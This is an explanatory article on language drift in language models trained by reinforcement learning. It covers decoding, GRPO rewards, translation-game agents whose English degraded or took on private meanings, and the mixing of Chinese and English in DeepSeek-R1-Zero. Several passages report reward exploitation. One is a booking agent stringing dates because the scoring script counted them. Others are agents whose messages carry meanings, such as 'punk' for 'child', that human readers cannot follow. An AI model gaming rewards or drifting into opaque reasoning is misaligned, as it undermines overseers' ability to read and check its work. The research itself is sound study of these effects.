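# Language drift and foreign-language tokens in language models trained by reinforcement learning

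## How reward training and decoding decide which token comes next

Language drift occurs when a language model's vocabulary, grammar, word meanings or choice of language moves away from ordinary human usage during training. The most obvious sign is an unrequested foreign word. In late August 2025, a few people who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a question in English may have seen the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed this to a server fault that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. The fault did not involve reinforcement learning, but the Thai word got into the answer the way most foreign words do, because its probability rose and random sampling then selected it. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely,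 can raise the same probabilities by changing the model itself.

### From scores to tokens

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time. It picks each token from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which covers every language the model handles. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, sorted the vocabulary of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, by script. Of its 151,936 tokens, 94,666 are Latin, 27,658 are Chinese or Japanese, 10,355 are numbers, punctuation and other symbols, and 19,257 cover all the remaining scripts. Nearly one token in five in the vocabulary is Chinese or Japanese, and the model uses the same vocabulary when the user writes in English.

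At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token on the list. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so every token, including the Thai greeting, keeps some probability at every step. That probability may be tiny for a single token, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that the total over all unlikely tokens need not be: if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

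Some foreign tokens also have an advantage because their vectors are long. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the token's vector by one that summarises the text so far. If the two point in similar directions, a longer token vector gives a higher logit. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common scripts. This helps to explain why Chinese characters appear in Hebrew sentences but, as they concede, not why they appear in English ones, because English tokens have long vectors too.

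Decoding is the separate step of choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example with five possible continuations of "the quick brown", including 狐狸, the Chinese word for fox.

| Temperature | fox | dog | cube | 狐狸 | after | 狐狸 after a top-p cut at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
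| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | removed |
| 0.3 | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.023 | removed |
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.069 | removed |
| 1.0 | 0.365 | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.162 |
| 2.0 | 0.276 | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.171 | 0.163 | 0.205 |

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, so the Chinese word's probability rises with temperature from nearly zero to about one in six. (The zeros in the table are small numbers after rounding.) Before the draw, top-p sampling ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. With p at 0.75, this removes the Chinese word at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 1 the word stays in the set and becomes slightly more likely, because "after" is removed and the remaining probabilities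 are scaled up. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is "fox" in every row, so greedy text can lack a foreign word that appears regularly in sampled text.

A cut at 0.75 is severe. Anthropic gives 0.99 or 0.999 as its typical threshold, which removes only the far end of the tail.

Foreign words are most likely to appear where many continuations are about equally likely. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese answers from Command R, a model built by Cohere, and found nine places where the text switched to English. An average of 3.56 tokens survived the top-p cut at those places, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. The entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates, averaged 1.23 at those places and 0.36 elsewhere. Nine places is a very small sample, but the result is what we would expect from the formula.

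### What the training stages score

The logits come from training, which usually has three stages. In pre-training the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The quantity to minimise is the average of −log P(next token | text so far). As Aboulalaâ shows, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the corpus and the model:

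D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

P is the corpus distribution and Q is the model's. The divergence grows without limit as Q approaches zero for text that has nonzero probability under P. Real text contains language switches, such as English articles with Chinese names, Ukrainian forum posts full of English computing terms, and Spanish textbooks for English speakers. A model that assigned almost no probability to these switches would do badly on this measure.

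Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of example prompts and answers, which teaches the model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. The language of the examples affects which language the model answers in. When Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Command R on English examples only, the share of answers in which every line was in the user's language fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. Fine-tuning on a mixture that was still 90% English raised it to 98.3%.

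Both stages train the model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning trains it on scores for its own outputs. The model in training, called the policy, writes complete outputs, called rollouts. The training process scores each rollout and updates the policy to make the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable. In many systems the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. The policy can learn to exploit this network's errors, but the reward model scores the whole text that people would rate, and raters would presumably mark down an answer that switched languages halfway through.

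Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a short program compares the final answer with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) explains that this reward is attractive because it can't drift or become sycophantic, and anyone can audit it line by line. But it measures only what the programmer wrote into it. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and a check on the answer doesn't score the language of that chain. A correct answer earns 1 whether the chain is in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two.

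Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, shows what follows from this. For each prompt it samples a group of rollouts and gives rollout i an advantage:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses groups of eight. Suppose two of the eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.) The parameters then move, leaving aside some details about length and a limit on the size of each step, in the direction of

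Σ over rollouts A(i) × Σ over tokens ∇ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where ∇ log P is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more probable. There is a single A(i) for the entire rollout. If one of the two correct rollouts has a sentence of Chinese in the middle, each of its characters gets the same +1.73 as the line of arithmetic that found the answer.

A token that makes no difference to the answer will appear in wrong rollouts as well as right ones, so its positive and negative advantages should cancel out in the long run, although chance can favour it for a while. But if the model reasons better in a particular language, rollouts in that language succeed more often and receive positive advantages more often. They then become more common in the next round of sampling, where they are reinforced further. This can happen even if no part of the reward refers to language.

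Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, report that the models they examined mixed languages in their reasoning but mostly kept the final answer in the language of the prompt. They attribute this to training signals that apply to the answer but not the reasoning. They did not track the behaviour during training, so this is an explanation after the fact. It is also incomplete, because a reward program that only compares a numerical answer with the correct one doesn't score the language of the sentence containing the answer either. The habit of answering in the user's language probably owes more to supervised fine-tuning.

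The KL penalty is the one part of the usual training recipe that indirectly protects the language. It subtracts β × D(policy‖reference) from the policy's training objective, where the reference is normally the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is largest when the policy gives substantial probability to tokens that were almost impossible under the reference. If a foreign token's probability rises from 0.01% under the reference to 10% under the policy, and the other tokens' probabilities shrink proportionally, the divergence at that position is about 0.6. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a LessWrong post, reports experiments on small models with positive values of β between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, the penalty at that position would be about 0.0006, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

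A larger β also discourages useful changes, because the penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, whether a better method of solving equations or a stray Thai word. If the reference model already mixes languages, mixing them at the same rate adds no penalty. Some developers drop the penalty by setting β to zero, as in the run reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

### Four departures from ordinary usage

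Researchers use overlapping names for what comes out of all this, and it helps to fix four of them.

Language mixing is the use of two or more languages in one output when the prompt did not ask for it. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a question in English about how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model begins reasoning in English and finds that the least common multiple is 60, switches to Chinese for the next step, listing the multiples of 60, and returns to English for the conclusion. Marchisio and colleagues call erroneous mixing "language confusion" and reserve "code-switching" for the natural alternation of bilingual people. Much mixed text is acceptable, such as a Korean explanation that contains the word "Python".

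A stray foreign token is an isolated token from another language with no evident function. The word 狐狸 ("fox") after "the quick brown" would not count, since it is the right noun in the wrong language. A clear case is 并不意味 ("does not mean"). *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* reports it among the odd tokens in solutions to school arithmetic problems, where the reasoning continues as if it weren't there.

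Cross-lingual collapse is a trend over a training run. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) introduced the term for the chain of thought's return to the model's dominant pre-training language, usually English, while accuracy rises. An English chain of thought in response to a Ukrainian question demonstrates collapse only if there is evidence that the model reasoned in Ukrainian earlier in the run. After a complete collapse, the reasoning may contain no language mixing, because every sentence is in English.

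Drift can occur within one language, without any foreign words. The LessWrong post mentions "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers", ordinary English words that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used strangely in its reasoning. A reader's comment under the post describes a small Qwen model that was trained to forecast prediction markets, with a penalty for reasoning much shorter or longer than 1,000 tokens. Its English degraded into nearly grammatical sentences that meant very little. The case illustrates this kind of drift but is anecdotal, because the commenter had deleted the logs and could show only one example.

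Readers often can't tell from the text alone which of these a passage belongs to. Finding out whether a Chinese passage helped the model reach its answer requires an intervention. For instance, Wang and colleagues blocked all tokens outside a chosen script during the reasoning and compared accuracy with and without the block.

### How researchers count foreign text, and what the counts miss

The simplest method is to check which script each character belongs to. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, puts Korean syllables, Cyrillic letters and Chinese characters in separate ranges, so a few lines of code can find any character outside the expected range. Zhang and colleagues count a response as confused if it contains at least one character from an unintended script. This check is fast and catches every Chinese character in an English text, but it misses Spanish words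 there because both languages use Latin letters. For the same reason, it misses Russian words in a Ukrainian text and can miss Chinese words in a Japanese one. It also wrongly flags "Python" or "ReLU" in a Korean answer. Zhang and colleagues consider it a central difficulty that rules like this can't tell a mistake from legitimate mixing.

A word ratio turns the script check into a proportion. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* removes mathematical notation, splits the remaining text into words, assigns each word to a script and divides the count for the target language by the total. Words that combine English letters with another script form a separate class. The ratio tracks gradual change over a training run well, which suits the paper's purpose, but it would miss a handful of stray tokens because English words often made up 15 to 20% of the text even in runs that mostly kept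 to the target language. On inspection, these words came from short English connecting phrases and technical terms.

Telling Spanish from English requires a language classifier, usually fastText, a small program that needs a certain amount of text to guess the language well. Marchisio and colleagues run it line by line, and only on lines of more than four words. They judged existing tools too unreliable for single words, so they use rules instead. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, they search for words from an English dictionary. In languages with Latin script, they look only for characters from other scripts, so they miss a French word in a German sentence. Their word-level score excludes every response that failed the line-level check. They point out that a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts entirely in English therefore gets 1% on lines and 100%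 on words, which is why they report a combined figure.

Wang and colleagues also classify line by line, and label a line "unknown" if the classifier's confidence is below 0.5. They note that these lines are mostly symbols or mix several languages, so much of the mixing within sentences must end up in the "unknown" class. They compute an entropy from the remaining language shares. With natural logarithms, a mix of 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French scores about 1.03, and text in a single language scores zero. The entropy measures mixing well but detects collapse into one language poorly, because a model that answers every Ukrainian question with purely English reasoning scores zero, the same as a model that never leaves Ukrainian.

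A classifier that assigns one language label to a whole response is even coarser. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning was classified this way as target-language text even though it often contained Chinese and English words.

Noticing a misplaced English word such as "marinade" requires reading the text, and for thousands of outputs, another language model does this in practice. In the LessWrong experiments, xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave each response a single score from 0 to 100 based on its use of non-English text, grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and wordiness. A judge like this can catch both Spanish in English text and misused English. But because the score combines all five criteria, a ten-point drop may come from Chinese characters, bad grammar or rambling.

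With any detector, the result depends on whether tokens or responses are counted. The token rate is the share of all tokens that are foreign, and the response rate is the share of outputs that contain at least one foreign token. If each of 100 answers runs to 5,000 tokens and contains one Chinese token, the response rate is 100% and the token rate is 0.02%. Response rates also rise with length because a longer output has more tokens that could be foreign. Marchisio and colleagues stopped every answer at 100 tokens, but a reasoning model can easily write 5,000 before its answer, so response rates from the two settings are not comparable.

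## Translation agents whose English drifted, 2019 to 2020

Reinforcement learning distorted models' language years before anyone applied it to long chains of reasoning. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small networks to imitate 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then had two copies bargain with each other for points. When both copies learned from the results, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one copy and added a round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. With these safeguards, the learning copy's average score against the imitation-only model rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, while its perplexity on human messages (a measure of how badly it predicts them) rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

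*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) shows how far language can drift without such safeguards. Its booking assistant earned reward for giving customers the information they asked for. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 61% to 79%, but perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. BLEU, which scores a text from 0 to 100 on the words and short phrases it shares with a human reference, fell from 18.9 to 1.4. The assistant had learned to string together train numbers and dates because the scoring script counted them.

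Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chose translation for *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* because it provides a reference for what every message should mean. A conversation has many good replies, so a low BLEU score there doesn't always mean bad language.

### The translation game

The game has two agents. Agent A translates French into English and agent B translates English into German. Lee and colleagues first trained each agent separately on transcripts of TED talks, and then trained them together on captions of photographs, which exist in all three languages. One round of the joint training goes like this:

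1. Agent A reads a French caption and samples an English message.
2. Agent B reads the message, but not the French, and assigns a probability to the correct German caption.
3. Agent A receives log p(German caption | message) as its reward, and a policy-gradient update makes its tokens more probable if the reward was better than expected.
4. Agent B trains on the same pair by ordinary supervised learning, so that the German caption becomes more probable given that message.

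The English caption plays no part in the training, and the researchers used it only to check the messages afterwards.

Joint training raised the German BLEU score from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, agent A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the word "table". Agent B translated this into a good German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

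In one run, agent A used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference had "child". Nothing in the training data connects the two words. The likely explanation is that agent A happened to sample "punk" a few times, agent B learned to translate it as "Kind" (German for "child"), and "punk" then earned agent A a good reward.

Agent A also had no incentive to stop writing. Its messages grew so long that the researchers capped them at the length of the French sentence. Excess length lowers BLEU, so the cap also makes the fall in the English score easier to interpret.

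The drift improved the German translations only slightly. When Lee and colleagues froze agent A and trained only agent B, the German score still reached 22.37, so about three quarters of the gain came from agent B adapting to captions. Training agent A as well added 2.1 points to the German score but lowered the English score by nearly 15.

### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

Lee and colleagues tried two additions to agent A's reward. The first was the log-likelihood of the message under a separate language model trained on ordinary English:

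R = log p(German caption | message) + β × log p(message)

The second used a network trained to match pictures with captions. The network scored how well the message identified the right photograph, and this score entered the reward in the same way. The language model in the table below was trained on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Training | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
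|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent B only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both agents, with images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both agents, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both agents, with language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The language model restored most of the lost English, but a high likelihood only shows that a sentence looks like English, not that it has the intended meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion" and sends "democracy is a political system". The sentence is fluent, and a partner that had learned the code could decode it.

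Their word counts show the same problem in the real messages. On sentences from TED talks, they checked how often a message contained a word of a given class when the reference did. Adding the language model raised this share from 22% to 55% for "to" and from 57% to 72% for words like "the" and "a". For nouns it rose only from 38% to 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. Adding images as well raised the share from 39% to 43% for nouns, from 21% to 33% for adjectives, and from 18% to 26% for verbs.

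Token frequencies moved in opposite directions under different rewards. Training on the German reward alone flattened the distribution: the agent used common words less often and spread its messages over 3,197 distinct tokens, compared with 2,867 before joint training, even though each message became more repetitive. The language-model reward made the distribution too sharp, with only 2,438 distinct tokens and a surplus of quotation marks, which are common in text corpora but rare in captions. A reward for likelihood would be expected to have this effect, since the most probable English differs from typical English. The combination with images produced frequencies closest to those before joint training.

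The images had a modest benefit, raising the BLEU score of the English by 1.1 to 2.0 points with each of the four language models that Lee and colleagues tried. Scores often varied by about as much between repeated runs. Their significance test compared sentences from one run of each kind, so it does not show how much the difference would vary with a new random seed. The gap between fluency and meaning is better established, partly because a second group found it in a different game.

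Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to describe one of two clip-art scenes so that a listener could pick it out. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model, and human listeners using its captions chose correctly 78% of the time. After the speaker was trained with rewards alongside an artificial listener, that listener chose correctly 82% of the time, but people did so only 62% of the time. Adding a KL penalty raised the average log-probability of a message under a language model from −442 to −11.75, close to the original captions' −8.63, but people still chose correctly only 69% of the time.

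Meanings shifted even in a version where Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model and used the reward only to select one of 20 captions it had sampled. One such speaker described a tent on the ground with "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" to mean "ground".

They then restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward also trained both agents' image-processing networks, the artificial listener scored 96% and human listeners 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people had to guess, but the artificial listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had given the phrase an extra meaning, such as the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. They call this pragmatic drift. Checking whether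 messages are grammatical and true can't detect it.

### Changing the training instead of the reward

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, returned to the translation game without changing the reward. They borrowed an idea from research on the evolution of human language, that regular patterns survive more easily than arbitrary ones when each generation learns from a limited number of the previous generation's sentences.

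Their procedure starts with a pretrained pair of agents, the students. Copies of them, the teachers, train on the translation task for 4,000 steps and begin to drift. The teacher that writes English then translates French captions by greedy decoding, and the corresponding student imitates these translations for 200 steps. The student that writes German spends another 300 steps adapting to its partner's new English. The next teachers are copies of the updated students.

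Without this procedure, joint training raised the German score from 15.68 to 27.11 and cut the English score from 29.39 to 14.5, according to the results table, though the accompanying text gives the English drop as 10.2 points. Seeded iterated learning reached 28.29 in German and kept the English score at 29.4. Lu and colleagues passed an approximate gradient from the German loss back through the choice of English words instead of using a policy gradient, so the drift in the earlier experiment can't simply be a product of noisy policy-gradient updates.

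The short imitation phase seems to filter out some of the drift. In most rounds, a language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than its teacher's. In a simpler game with an artificial vocabulary, Lu and colleagues also had the student copy the teacher's full probability distribution instead of its greedy choices, and found that long imitation then passed on more of the drift. When they stopped the procedure partway through the translation experiment and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply while the German kept improving, so the pressure to drift had been present throughout.

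A simpler method, mixing the original translation examples into every training step much as Lewis and colleagues had done, did nearly as well, scoring 27.35 in German and 29.73 in English. Human judges slightly preferred the output of seeded iterated learning, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. Seeded iterated learning made the English more fluent but did not improve the meaning of the messages. A network that had to find the right photograph among 20 succeeded 21.7% of the time with the new English and 21.9% with the old.

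Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, tried giving the same words more than one job. Their simplest model has an instructor that sees one of two shapes and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor that pushes a button. Let i be the probability that the instructor sends the conventionally correct message, and e the probability that the executor obeys its literal meaning. Under a reward for the right button, gradient training changes them at these rates:

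di/dt = e − ½ and de/dt = i − ½

If the instructor's accuracy (i) and the executor's rate of obedience (e) initially sum to less than 1, both fall to zero. For example, if the instructor starts out right 20% of the time and the executor obeys 70% of the time, the executor ends up pushing blue whenever it reads "push red". The pair still earns full reward, because the instructor writes "push red" when blue is correct.

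Jacob and colleagues then add a second task that reverses the correct button for each shape. It has its own instructor but uses the same executor. If both instructors start out alike, their initial effects on the executor cancel. The instructors then adapt to what the executor already does, and Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor that starts above 50% never reverses its meanings. The proof covers only this tiny model, in which each agent has a single adjustable number.

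A weaker version of the effect appeared in MiniRTS, a strategy game where one network selects from 500 instructions written by people and another carries them out. The wording of the instructions was fixed, but their meaning drifted. After training on a single set of rules, the executor sometimes built a spearman when told to build a swordman. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so the mistake helped it win. The probability of building a unit other than the one named, summed over all unit types, was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. When paired with an instructor it had not trained with, the executor trained on three sets won 60.7% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the single-rule executor. Tripling the single-rule executor's training raised its win rate to only 59.2%.

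### From translation agents to reasoning models

Current reasoning models are trained with almost the same incentive. The chain of thought corresponds to the English message and the final answer to the German caption, and the reward still applies only to the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that such a reward places no limit on how far the chain can drift. As with the translation agents, a penalty that keeps the reasoning close to ordinary English can't guarantee that its words keep their ordinary meanings.

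Other parts of the comparison are weaker. In the translation game, agent B could learn that "punk" meant "child". A reasoning model reads its own chain of thought, so there is no separate partner to learn a code, although an update that reinforces an odd word also reinforces the answer that followed it. Agent B also never saw the French, so the message had to contain everything it needed. A reasoning model can still see the question when it writes its answer, so an odd word in the chain may carry no information.

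The translation agents were also tiny, with a single recurrent layer of 256 units, and they wrote captions of about a dozen words. How quickly they lost their grammar is weak evidence about a large model trained on far more text.

These agents drifted within English, which matters most for the question of foreign words. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the agent that wrote English chose from 11,552 tokens built for English. It could combine fragments into non-words such as "cfighting", but it had no Chinese vocabulary to switch to. Qwen3, by contrast, uses one vocabulary for all its languages.

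## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the mixing of Chinese and English

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose chains of thought sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language when it trained the successor, R1. The reward seemed to lower accuracy slightly, and researchers have since disagreed about whether mixing languages helps a model reason or is only a by-product of training.

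### Training without examples

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They used a short English template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The template contained no instruction about language.

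The reward was the sum of an equally weighted accuracy score and format score. To measure accuracy, a program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and ran the model's code on test cases. The format score depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models here because they had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

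At each of 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at a temperature of 1, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The KL penalty did little to prevent language mixing. Its coefficient was 0.001, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty no longer discouraged any mixing the model had already learned, so it could slow the drift towards mixing but not limit the total.

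Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero had "poor readability" and occasionally combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought, but they don't say how often. They suggest that the cause might be the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. That would explain which languages appeared, but not why the model didn't keep to one of them. A likely reason is that R1-Zero had no fine-tuning stage and neither part of its reward favoured the user's language.

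### The language-consistency reward

For R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an additional reward:

R(language) = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

This term was added directly to the total reward. A chain of thought entirely in the target language scored 1 on this term, and one with a fifth of its words in another language scored 0.8.

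GRPO can magnify a difference of 0.2 in the language reward, even though it is small next to the reward for a correct answer. Suppose all four rollouts for a prompt are correct, but three are entirely in the target language and the fourth has 10% of its words in another. Their rewards then differ only in the language term, which is 1 for the first three and 0.9 for the fourth. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.043 gives the mixed rollout an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. On problems that the model nearly always solves, the language reward therefore strongly penalizes even light mixing.

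Guo and colleagues tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy was comparable on the mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on the coding benchmark. Guo and colleagues plot the scores as curves and do not state the drop in coding accuracy in points.

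This is weak evidence that mixing helps. Wang and colleagues cite the result as a drop in performance from R1's language reward, but the comparison used only the 7-billion-parameter model and showed no clear loss in mathematics, where later studies looked for the benefit. The coding loss could also have come from the way words were counted. If the count included program code, a Chinese solution that quoted code would have lost reward for its English keywords. Guo and colleagues don't say how they counted such words.

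They do give scores for R1-Zero and for successive stages of R1, and it is tempting to look for the price of readability there.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after first fine-tuning | R1 after training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
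| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The final R1 is more readable than R1-Zero but scores lower on the Chinese math olympiad and on GPQA. The scores fell after the first fine-tuning, before the language reward was added, and rose during the stage that used it. Guo and colleagues attribute the early drop to the small number of fine-tuning examples.

The reward did not end the mixing either. Guo and colleagues still saw it often in the second round of reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts were in several languages. Before that round, they had sampled about 600,000 correct chains of thought for another stage of fine-tuning and discarded those with mixed languages. They also warn that R1 may reason in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

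### Which training stage produces the mixing

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from different stages of training on MATH500, a set of 500 high-school and early university mathematics problems, in English and in Chinese translation. All models used greedy decoding. A program removed mathematical notation from the answers and then counted every change between Chinese characters and English words. The table gives the results for the Chinese prompts. The QwQ models are reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team.

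| Model | Latest main training stage | Answers with a switch | Tokens between switches | Share of tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 586 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.08% |
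| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 688 | 0.38% |

With English prompts, none of the RLVR models switched in more than 0.6% of answers. The mixing ran almost entirely from Chinese into English.

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and human feedback suppress language mixing and that RLVR brings it back. The Qwen models fit this account well. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote longer answers than the Instruct model, which alone would raise the share containing a switch, but it also switched languages about nine times as often per token.

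DeepSeek's models fit the pattern less well. R1-Zero, the model that prompted the discussion, switched in fewer answers than R1 and less often per token than V3, which had no comparable reasoning training. Li and colleagues think greedy decoding may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that the language reward used to train R1 affected how much English it used more than how many answers contained a switch. The last column shows that a larger share of R1-Zero's text was in English (0.82%, compared with 0.38% for R1), so it must have stayed in English longer after each switch. R1's reward depends on the proportion of words in the target language, which is consistent with its lower share of English. The reward does little to discourage a single English word in a long Chinese answer, but one such word is enough to put the answer in the "with a switch" column.

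The most direct comparison for R1-Zero is with V3-Base, the model it started from. V3-Base switched languages in 32.2% of its answers, three times R1-Zero's rate, but Li and colleagues set this figure aside because V3-Base tended to ramble and failed to stop. They acknowledge that most RLVR models also went through other training stages, and they call their claim about RLVR preliminary.

Li and colleagues examined checkpoints from a GRPO run on a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using English problems. The share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 66% after 400 steps, 86% after 1,200 and 100% after 1,800. At first, mixed answers scored higher on average (0.438) than answers in one language (0.281). They argue that GRPO therefore reinforced the mixing.

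The rise is striking, but its explanation is less certain. Li and colleagues say that mixed answers did consistently better, but at step 1,200 the answers in one language had the higher average (0.611 compared with 0.555). All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint was probably measured on 64 answers or a small multiple of that. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, whereas the reported differences are between averages over a whole checkpoint. If the sample covered several problems, some of the gap could exist because mixed answers were more often given to easier ones.

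Distillation, which means fine-tuning one model on another's outputs, can spread language mixing without any reward. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models this way, from about 800,000 examples. Wang and colleagues compared three of them with the models they started from, measuring mixing by the entropy of the languages in the reasoning. Average entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.18, from 0.17 to 0.26 and from 0.07 to 0.23, even though the examples included reasoning that DeepSeek had filtered to remove mixed languages.

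### What happens when decoding blocks the switches

In QwQ-32B-Preview's answers, Li and colleagues found several kinds of language switch that could plausibly be useful. The model often used English technical terms in Chinese sentences. For division by zero, it wrote "undefined", which takes one token, while the two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Other switches look like habit, such as "wait a minute" or the heading "Final Answer" in an otherwise Chinese solution. The model sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

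Their first experiment prevented all switches by setting the probability of English words to zero at every decoding step, except in mathematical expressions. With Chinese prompts, this lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.0017 in a paired test, which compares the two results for each problem.

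The result reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, where the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues reason that its pre-training data probably contained such questions mostly in Chinese, but that it kept switching to English as it does on other problems, where switching helps. Without any restriction, it scored 87.7% on the Chinese version of these questions and 84.3% on the English one. On MATH500 the reverse was true, with 90.6% in Chinese and 92.6% in English. On both benchmarks, the model was more accurate when it used more of the language in which it already scored higher.

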